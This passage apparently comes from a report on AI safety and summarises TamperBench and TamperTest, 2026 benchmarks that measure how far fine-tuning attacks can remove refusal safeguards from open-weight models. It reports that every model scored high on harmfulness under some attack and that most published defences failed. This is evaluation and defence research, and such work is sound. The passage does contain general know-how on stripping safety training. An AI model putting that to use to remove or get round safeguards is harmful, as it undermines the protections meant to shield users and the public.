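Without a certificate, developers have to rely on tests, and the results depend heavily on how hard the testers try. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When outside teams attack the same kinds of defence, the best resist only several hundred steps.

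TamperBench applies nine attacks to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each pair of model and attack, an automated search tries 40 settings. Hossain and colleagues score the harmfulness of the replies from 0 to 1, and keep the most harmful result that lowers the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. Without that limit, an attack can produce a model that complies with every request but is too impaired to help much. In one case, fine-tuning for harmfulness alone cut a model's general knowledge score from 59% to 18%.

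Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B with published defences, and most of these did no better than the original. The defence that lowered the worst score most, by 0.12, also reduced the model's general knowledge score from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Even fine-tuning on harmless data made many models more likely to help with harmful requests.

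A defence can work well against a limited attack and still fail against a stronger one. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful training data, one carefully tuned defence cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength version of the same attack, the score was 0.82 or higher with every defence in that experiment.

Recovery time also depends on where testers set the target. *TamperTest*, a 2026 framework, tracks safety and general ability throughout fine-tuning and combines them into one score that distinguishes a model that degrades early from one that degrades only near the end. The score doesn't rely on a single threshold, but it still applies only to the attacks tested and to the version of the weights they started from.

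TamperBench measures whether models keep refusing harmful requests, not whether they lack the knowledge to fulfil them. Limits on information should help refusal safeguards least, because an attacker needs so few bits to undo a refusal. Hossain and colleagues note that their framework could also test models that lack dangerous knowledge, such as those trained on filtered data, but they leave that to future work.
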